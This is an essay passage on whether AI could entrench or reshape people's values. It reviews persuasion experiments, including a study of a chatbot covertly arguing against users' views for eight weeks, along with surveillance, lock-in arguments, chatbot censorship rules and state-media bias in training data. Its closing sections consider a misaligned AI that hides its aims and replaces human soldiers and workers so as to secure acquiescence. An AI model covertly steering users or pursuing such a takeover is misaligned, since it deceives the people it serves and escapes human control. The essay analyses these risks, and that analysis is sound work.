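The most widely cited evidence for tailoring messages with AI is an experiment reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In it, 900 people debated an assigned topic, such as school uniforms, for about ten minutes against another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2 per cent higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with these facts than when it was a human without them.

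That figure combines the effect of debating an AI with the effect of tailoring. GPT-4 without personal data raised the odds by 21.9 per cent, a result that chance could easily explain. To isolate tailoring, one has to compare the two versions of GPT-4:

1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49

Personal data therefore raised the odds by about 49 per cent. If half of the people who debated the ordinary version ended up above some level of agreement, about 60 per cent would do so after debating the tailored version. But the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 49 to 69 per cent. Salvi and colleagues originally called the difference statistically significant. They withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error, and now say the comparison can't establish whether personalisation helped.

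*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) wrongly cites the headline figure of 81.2 per cent as the advantage over a persuader without personal data. It also wrongly reports a consensus that personalisation is decisive.

A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that personalisation helps a little. The researchers had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. They tried giving the models people's initial opinions and their reasons for them, and also training the models on personal details. On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than one point.

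Other changes mattered much more than personalisation. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told to be as persuasive as it could. Extra training for persuasion raised some models' effect by as much as 51 per cent. Each additional factual claim in a conversation went with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so personalisation had about the same effect as one or two more claims. The claims didn't have to be true, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

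Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, was about as close as the study came to tailoring a message to someone's values. It was one of the less successful strategies and did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive.

Personal data may add so little because even an unpersonalised chatbot can answer someone's objections as they come up. Because both the personalised and unpersonalised chatbots adjust during the conversation, the experiments measure the added effect of knowing about people beforehand. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a single 200-word message. Some of that advantage may come from adjusting to the person, although a conversation also has room for more facts.

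Not every study finds such a small benefit. Matz and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, reported that ChatGPT's messages on topics including consumer products, health and politics were more effective when they matched people's personality, politics or moral concerns. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested charity appeals in two studies. Tailored appeals raised more than generic ones in only one study, and appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person consistently did worse than generic ones. Tailoring can therefore make a message less persuasive when the persuader misjudges people, as may have happened when the atheists misquoted the Bible to Zaitseva.

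There is little sign so far that tailoring a weak argument to ordinary personal details makes it strong. Newer models might use personal information better, especially if they have years of someone's private conversations instead of six facts from a form.

### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

A single conversation can't show what happens when people use the same AI every day. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came closer to testing everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, in which 3,160 American voters used a chatbot for ordinary tasks. After four weeks of getting used to it, some participants unknowingly received a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. This version raised the subject only when it was relevant, and at most once per conversation. The researchers paid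 participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

After eight weeks, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no version of the question. Other participants used an unbiased chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds. That conversation moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

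The hidden persuader rarely got a chance to speak. After five weeks only a third of its users had heard it mention basic income, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's news page and suggested economic topics for discussion. Even then, 40 per cent never heard about it. But lack of opportunity doesn't fully explain the small effect. Receiving the biased version raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the average effect on those it reached was about

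0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is still a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. The hidden arguments were short, with a median of 54 words mentioning basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to argue heard more than twice as many arguments as those who gave it the fewest, but their views shifted no more.

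Users with the biased version were also slightly more likely to say that it was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it, although they used it about as much as others did during the study. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to argue more openly to have much influence, which would make the attempt easier to detect.

Some of the effect of an open conversation lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 per cent of it remained after a month. Velez and colleagues ran a side experiment in which participants discussed social media with a chatbot that favoured it. The effect was 0.17 standard deviations at first and 0.10 three weeks later.

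By comparison, China's new textbooks moved students' political attitudes by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. One chatbot conversation moved opinions further than years of politics lessons, but researchers measured its effect within minutes, whereas some of the Chinese students had left school up to four years earlier. If an effect of 0.36 faded to two-fifths of its size within a month, it would be 0.14, within the textbooks' range, and it might keep falling. This comparison is rough because the topics and questions were different. It would be useful to know whether more conversations add to the effect, but these experiments don't test that.

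Using an AI repeatedly seems to change how people feel about it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five days. Some versions of the AI remembered earlier conversations or had details from a questionnaire, and one had neither. How close people felt to the AI, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on whether it knew anything about them. Personalisation did affect how much people disclosed and how they received advice. Akbulut and colleagues also cite an earlier trial in which an AI that remembered previous chats seemed more like a friend and less like a tool. Neither study measured whether people adopted the AI's values, and the 2026 study covered only five days of use.

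### A trusted adviser from childhood

These experiments tested adult volunteers, mostly on one political issue at a time. The participants already had values, could look things up elsewhere, and could close the chat. The states and churches in the historical record often worked on children for a decade and tried to keep rival views away from them. The outcomes differ too, because people can change their opinion about a policy without changing their values. The scale used by Velez and colleagues did include a question about whether everyone should be guaranteed enough income to live on, which is close to the preference for state support that has lasted for decades among East Germans. But they measured it right after the conversation or the eight weeks of use.

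On one reading of this evidence, there is little reason to think past projects failed because they couldn't tailor their messages. Tailoring adds little in the best experiments, and even eight weeks of steering people individually had almost no effect. Some of the most effective historical projects didn't tailor their messages. The East German coming-of-age ceremony was much the same for every child, and it replaced confirmation because officials penalized those who refused. Many Moriscos would probably have remained Muslim however well the priests had chosen their arguments, since becoming Christian did so little to improve their lives.

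On the other reading, the experiments have tested the wrong thing. A girl might get an AI tutor at five that teaches her to read and remembers her dog's name. At eleven she might ask it whether she has to forgive a friend who lied, and at fifteen whether she is a bad person for not wanting to go to church. The tutor would answer thousands of small questions with the same slight lean, without ever giving a political speech. Unlike listeners to state radio, she would have no reason to discount what she heard if she didn't know that anyone had chosen her tutor's opinions.

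The obstacles that limited the hidden chatbot might not limit a tutor either. Adults seldom gave the chatbot a chance to discuss basic income, but a tutor can choose the topic of the next lesson. A child who grew up with the tutor would also have fewer settled opinions to overcome.

Families provide some support for this worry. Young Germans whose parents came from the East tended to want more from the state, even though they had never lived under communism. Parents talk to their children every day for years and know more about them than any dataset could contain. But parents also feed their children, love them and set an example, and nothing in that evidence suggests that they pass on their values by fitting arguments to each child. An AI tutor might win some of the trust that parents have, but that trust might not extend to questions about God or forgiveness. Soviet pupils also saw their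 teachers almost every day for years, and the best educated of them became the most critical of the system.

Keeping the control hidden for that long would be hard too. Some users became suspicious of the biased chatbot within eight weeks, even though it was deliberately restrained. Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders can detect a change by repeatedly asking a chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers. A government could ban such tests, but older children might still compare what their tutors tell them with what their parents say. Teenagers also sometimes reject advisers they trusted completely as young children.

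The evidence is therefore fairly strong that better tailoring would not have rescued most past projects, but we can infer very little from it about an AI that people trust from early childhood. No experimenter could ethically give children a tutor with a hidden agenda and wait fifteen years. Researchers might learn something from a natural experiment if provinces or countries adopt AI tutors with different outlooks at different times, as happened with China's textbooks. But they would have to wait until the children had grown up to find out whether the values lasted.

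## Which other limits would AI remove, and which would remain?

An AI tutor could replace a bored teacher, but many past projects failed for reasons that had little to do with teaching. Governments couldn't tell what people privately believed, their leaders died, and some lost wars. AI might remove some of these obstacles even if it were no more persuasive than a schoolbook.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AI could remove nearly all of these limits. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They think AGI would make lock-in possible, meaning that some set of values could govern for so long that change becomes practically impossible. A government could store its values digitally without losing any detail, hand every job it depends on to AI systems that share those values,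 and use these systems to defeat any challenge. If most of the world's powers set up such an institution together, it could last for millions of years. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that this is feasible, not that it is likely. They are less sure that AI systems would stay faithful than that values could be stored or rivals held off.

This claim is about institutions. A government could last a million years even if its people despised it, so its survival wouldn't show that anyone's values had changed.

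The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The totalitarian threat* (2008) that the most brutal governments of the twentieth century needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used most of it to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. If he is right, a ruler whose power AI had secured would have no reason to stop trying to change people, and would have much more time to do it.

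### What rulers can see, and who works for them

Communist rulers had to guess people's beliefs from public displays such as portraits and parades. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) reports that AI has sharply cut the cost and labour of watching large populations, in democracies as well as dictatorships. Future systems might also detect lies or infer from years of private messages who has stopped believing.

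Even an accurate system would make many mistakes. Suppose 1 per cent of a million people secretly oppose the government, and the system correctly classifies 90 per cent of opponents and 90 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 9,000 of the 10,000 opponents, but also 99,000 other people, so only one in twelve people flagged will be an opponent. Even if a ruler doesn't mind punishing the innocent, doing so may make it harder to win people's loyalty. Religious conversion seems to have lasted better where converts could rely on the penalties ending, and people punished for a disloyalty they don't feel have little reason to become loyal.

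Better detection could still keep a ruler in power without changing anyone's mind. In Kuran's model, ten people could all join a protest because one was willing to start alone. If the police identify and arrest that person the night before, the other nine stay at home, whatever they think of the government.

AI could also help the nine. Assistants loyal to their users could collect promises to march and reveal them only once enough people had promised. But users would have to trust them with a dangerous secret, in a country where the government might license the assistants and own the data centres. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, accepts that new technology could help people share information and resist, but warns that surveillance could make resistance nearly impossible to organise.

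Past projects depended on people who didn't always do as they were told. Argentine teachers dropped official themes, and Soviet atheists visited believers without having read the Bible. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that even autocracies have needed some popular support or acquiescence, because they rely on citizens to work, pay taxes and fight. AI could end that dependence by doing the work. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse think a regime could secure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI supporters than from human ones. An AI teacher could deliver the whole curriculum in every village, and an AI guard might never refuse an order to shoot.

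All of this assumes that rulers can make AI obey. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that they can't, and that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. A dictator can threaten an official with prison, but that threat doesn't work on software. Finnveden and colleagues agree that people currently know less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling one another. They suspect that enough time and effort would solve the problem, since developers could test a system in many simulated situations and perhaps learn to read its thoughts. If nobody solves it and companies keep building more capable systems anyway, they expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, so a dictator's subjects would have little reason to welcome his loss of control.

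### Families, foreigners and everyday experience

AI could let a state monitor what families say at home more cheaply than it could run boarding schools. A grandmother who thinks a phone might report her may stop saying prayers at supper, and a child who never hears a prayer can't pass it on. The state wouldn't have to persuade anyone. But East Germany got most parents to drop religious upbringing by threatening their children's prospects, so AI would mainly make an old method cheaper.

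It is hard to predict whether families would resist being monitored at home, because a microphone in the kitchen would offend them more than a ban on German lessons but leave them much less freedom to respond.

Foreign countries also undermined official doctrines by being better places to live. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their own system when they saw that people elsewhere were richer and happier. In highlights of his chapter on Econlib (2005), he argues that a totalitarian state lasts only if each new set of leaders believes in it, but as long as freer countries exist, it has to expose its future leaders to them or fall dangerously behind. The historian Stephen Kotkin said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that such regimes face a similar problem with engineers, whom they need to compete with other powers but don't want to have their own ideas about politics.

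AI could ease this dilemma by doing the engineering, but the state would have to build the AI or borrow it. Russia has found this difficult. In July 2026 Vladimir Putin signed a law creating two categories of AI model, "sovereign" and "national". According to *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, the government's newspaper, both must conform to "traditional spiritual and moral values". Yet bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) reports that tests of five leading Russian models found that four were built on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The fifth, GigaChat, from the state bank Sber, failed at fairly basic tasks.

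The Russian government seems to have accepted this dependence. Meduza (2026) reports that the revised bill dropped a requirement to train the models only on Russian data and gave the government no power to ban foreign models. National models may use open foreign components. A state that wants to keep out foreign values may therefore import some of them through the model it relies on.

An honest assistant might make more difference than the uncensored internet did to the students in Beijing, because people could learn about politics without looking for it. A student who asked why her father's pay was late might learn that the local government was bankrupt.

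*Position* (2026) argues more generally that AI will either reinforce or destabilise the beliefs that sustain a country's institutions. Where everyone thinks the system is rigged, for example, nobody starts a business that depends on trust, and anyone who tried would fail, seeming to confirm the belief. An assistant that didn't repeat such beliefs might weaken them, but the paper concedes that those in control keep "coercive tools no AI can block".

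Everyday life contradicted many doctrines more effectively than any foreigner did. No chatbot can argue away an empty shop.

AI might help a ruler most by making people richer. Finnveden and colleagues give reasons to expect that a society with AGI could be extremely rich, and people would then have good reason to approve of whoever governed it. But a ruler who no longer needs workers also has less reason to share the wealth with them. *Algorithmic A-Legality* predicts that AI will leave authoritarian states with more redundant and disaffected citizens. Wealth also changes some values only slowly. For example, anti-Semitism persisted in West Germany during its economic boom.

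### Death and defeat

Caplan considers succession the biggest cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Mao's death allowed Deng Xiaoping to move China towards a market economy. In a later Econlib post, Caplan suggests that succession has this effect because revolutions bring fanatics to power, but an established regime attracts cautious opportunists, who vastly outnumber the fanatics after two generations.

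Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would rule for only four more years if nobody aged. The two findings are compatible because most dictators apparently lose power before old age matters, while Stalin and Mao, who tried hardest to remake people, both died in office.

AI might preserve a founder's goals after his death. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a government could keep an AI system with the original values and start a fresh copy for each important decision. It could also put the question to many copies with slightly different backgrounds and follow the majority. If each of three copies independently goes wrong 10 per cent of the time, the majority will be wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time:

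3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

This protects against random errors, but it is useless against a flaw that all the copies share.

A doctrine that never changed might also win fewer believers. The Soviet party replaced the revolutionary fighter with the skilled worker as its ideal within a few years, and the Catholic Church eventually embraced a Mexican shrine that one of its friars had distrusted. An AI that held to the founder's exact wishes could make such concessions only if the founder had allowed for them. Otherwise, the government might stay the same while its subjects lost interest in its doctrine.

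Military defeat has ended several of these regimes, including Nazi Germany and imperial Japan. 80,000 Hours warns that AI could make one country more powerful than the rest of the world combined. But two hostile states can't both have that advantage, so AI would make defeat more likely for some dictatorships. The risk of defeat would disappear only for a state that dominated the world, or for a world government, which Caplan calls the great political danger.

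In another Econlib post (2008), Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 per cent, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Both figures are guesses, and neither is about what people living under such a government would believe.

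However, a very long-lived government could change values just by waiting. If parents pass on a banned belief 80 per cent of the time and children hear it nowhere else, only about 1 per cent of families will still hold it after twenty generations. Most modern attempts to remake values ended within three generations.

### What governments already demand of chatbots

China sets numerical pass marks for the political compliance of chatbots. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes a national standard that requires companies to test their models on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions that breach "core socialist values" or incite subversion. It must also answer more than 95 per cent of the harmless ones, so a chatbot that refuses everything would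 fail. A companion set of test questions lists "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values.

China's separate rules for AI that imitates human personality and emotion took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that they also ban content that violates socialist core values. But the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the draft rules as aimed at addiction and other psychological harm, so not every rule about how a chatbot behaves is an attempt at indoctrination.

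Russia's motives look more ideological. Small Wars Journal's *For Russia, AI and “Traditional Values” are Part of the Same Security* (2026) traces Russia's AI policy to a military doctrine that has treated how people's values are formed as a battlefield since at least 2014.

American rules cover only the models that the federal government buys. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires these models to be neutral and not to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

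The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025) told agencies how to apply the order. Hickok (2026) criticises this memo for letting vendors evaluate their own products. A government that singles out one side's ideas as dogma is hard to trust as a judge of neutrality, but the rule covers only what agencies buy, so citizens can still use any chatbot they like.

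Governments can also influence chatbots that they neither own nor regulate. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a large public collection of training text. They found text matching China's state-coordinated media in 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents, and in up to 24 per cent of those that mentioned political leaders or institutions. They then trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, further on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80 per cent of the time.

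Commercial models show a similar pattern. Nine people compared answers to the same questions without knowing which language each had come from. In 75.3 per cent of cases, they rated the Chinese version more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than the English one. The original tests used models from 2023 and 2024, but Good Authority reports a newer test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, covering 38 countries. The less free a country's media, the more often the answers in its own language favoured those in power.

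The training experiment is strong evidence that state media can bias a model. The comparisons between languages are weaker evidence, because where critics are afraid to write, a model's training data will contain little criticism even if it includes no state media. Waight and colleagues measured the models' answers but not their effect on users. Those answers could influence people more than a state newspaper does, since a reader who discounts official praise may not recognise it when it comes from an American chatbot. The results also weaken the hope that competition will keep AI systems free of such bias, because rival companies' models can all pick it up if they are trained on much of the same text.

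Censorship and surveillance have advanced further. Ryan and colleagues report that AI now does much of China's online censorship and can delete banned material within seconds. The state is also developing tools to monitor opinion in minority languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan, which commercial models handle poorly. But more than 100 job advertisements for censors suggest that companies still need people to judge what is politically sensitive. Ryan and colleagues expect this need to shrink, and argue that constant filtering makes the official picture of the world seem normal, though they allow that some users may become cynical instead. They tested what the models refuse and leave out, so their results can't settle how Chinese users respond.

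### A ruler using AI and an AI acting for itself

A ruler usually wants people to hold some doctrine, or at least to recite it. A misaligned AI might have no use for a doctrine. If its goal were to build as many computers as possible, it wouldn't matter whether people believed in God or free markets, as long as nobody tried to stop construction. It would need only acquiescence, which is less than internalisation and in some ways less than compliance, because people wouldn't have to pledge anything.

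States have won acquiescence far more often than belief. The Soviet government under Brezhnev seems to have settled for acquiescence, and East Germany was quiet for most of the 36 years between its two great waves of protest. States have also been better at removing values, such as religious faith in East Germany, than at replacing them. Those removals are the more relevant precedents, and worrying ones, if an AI needed people to give up something, such as their insistence on making important decisions themselves.

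But most of those states relied on fear. An AI that openly threatened people would give them a strong reason to unite against it while they still could. One that hid its aims would instead have to keep providing benefits, such as medicines or an income. Until it could run power stations and factories itself, it would also need human help and would face some of the same problems as a ruler, including half-hearted helpers and people who changed sides.

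Acquiescence can also end suddenly, as it did in East Germany in 1989. That was dangerous for a government whose soldiers might refuse to shoot and whose economy would stop if workers stayed home. A crowd would be much less dangerous to an AI that had replaced both the soldiers and the workers.

A ruler could bring about this situation by accident. Replacing teachers, censors and soldiers with AI would leave fewer people who might disobey him, but also fewer who could help him if the AI stopped obeying. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a route that requires no plot. If AI gradually takes over the work that makes governments depend on their citizens, governments may stop serving people's interests. No one would have tried to remake people's values, which might not have changed at all, but those values would no longer have much influence on what happened.

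### How far the past is a guide

Any estimate of how far AI could change people's values depends on how well past attempts represent what is possible. The most successful projects are the easiest to miss, because their results look like ordinary culture. Few people think of indoctrination when French children grow up feeling French, although governments once worked hard to instill that feeling in villages that lacked it.

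This can badly distort the apparent success rate. Suppose that 100 governments try to instil a value and 60 succeed. In 50 of those 60 countries, the value comes to seem natural and nobody studies how people came to hold it. All 40 failures leave angry people and many police records. A historian who counts the known cases will find 10 successes and 40 failures, and conclude that such projects work one time in five.

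Some failures also vanish from the record. A decree that every official ignored may leave no trace except the decree itself. If 30 of the 40 failures disappeared, the historian would find 10 successes and 10 failures, which is much closer to the truth. Nobody knows how many successes or failures are missing, so the count can't be corrected.

The known cases are also connected. East Germany's universities took scientific atheism from the Soviet Union, and Soviet Estonia's secular rival to church confirmation closely resembled East Germany's. Several communist governments in eastern Europe fell within months of one another, after the same Soviet leader seemed unwilling to send in troops. Fourteen formerly communist countries thus provide far fewer than fourteen separate tests. If they failed because they shared bad methods, their failure is weak evidence about whether better methods would work.

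Even with better data, people could read the record in opposite ways. It could show the most that such efforts can achieve, because some of these governments had almost total control over schools, newspapers and prisons and still got disappointing results. Or it could understate what is possible, because these governments were badly staffed, kept contradicting themselves and mostly lasted for less than a lifetime. Caplan raises the same issue when he asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident.

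A ruler with obedient AI could plausibly fix faults in the organisation, such as ignorant lecturers, missing textbooks and dying leaders. The Moriscos' lack of any reward for converting was a fault in the policy, and better technology wouldn't have fixed it unless it also changed what the rulers wanted. Similarly, better lectures wouldn't have raised pay on collective farms.

China's thought-reform prisons come closest to showing a limit on how far argument can change people's values, since they combined complete control with months of individual attention. Their foreign prisoners mostly changed back after going home, but a government that never let anyone leave might have kept more of its converts. In Egypt, where rulers kept up their pressure on Christians for centuries, all but a small minority of families eventually converted.
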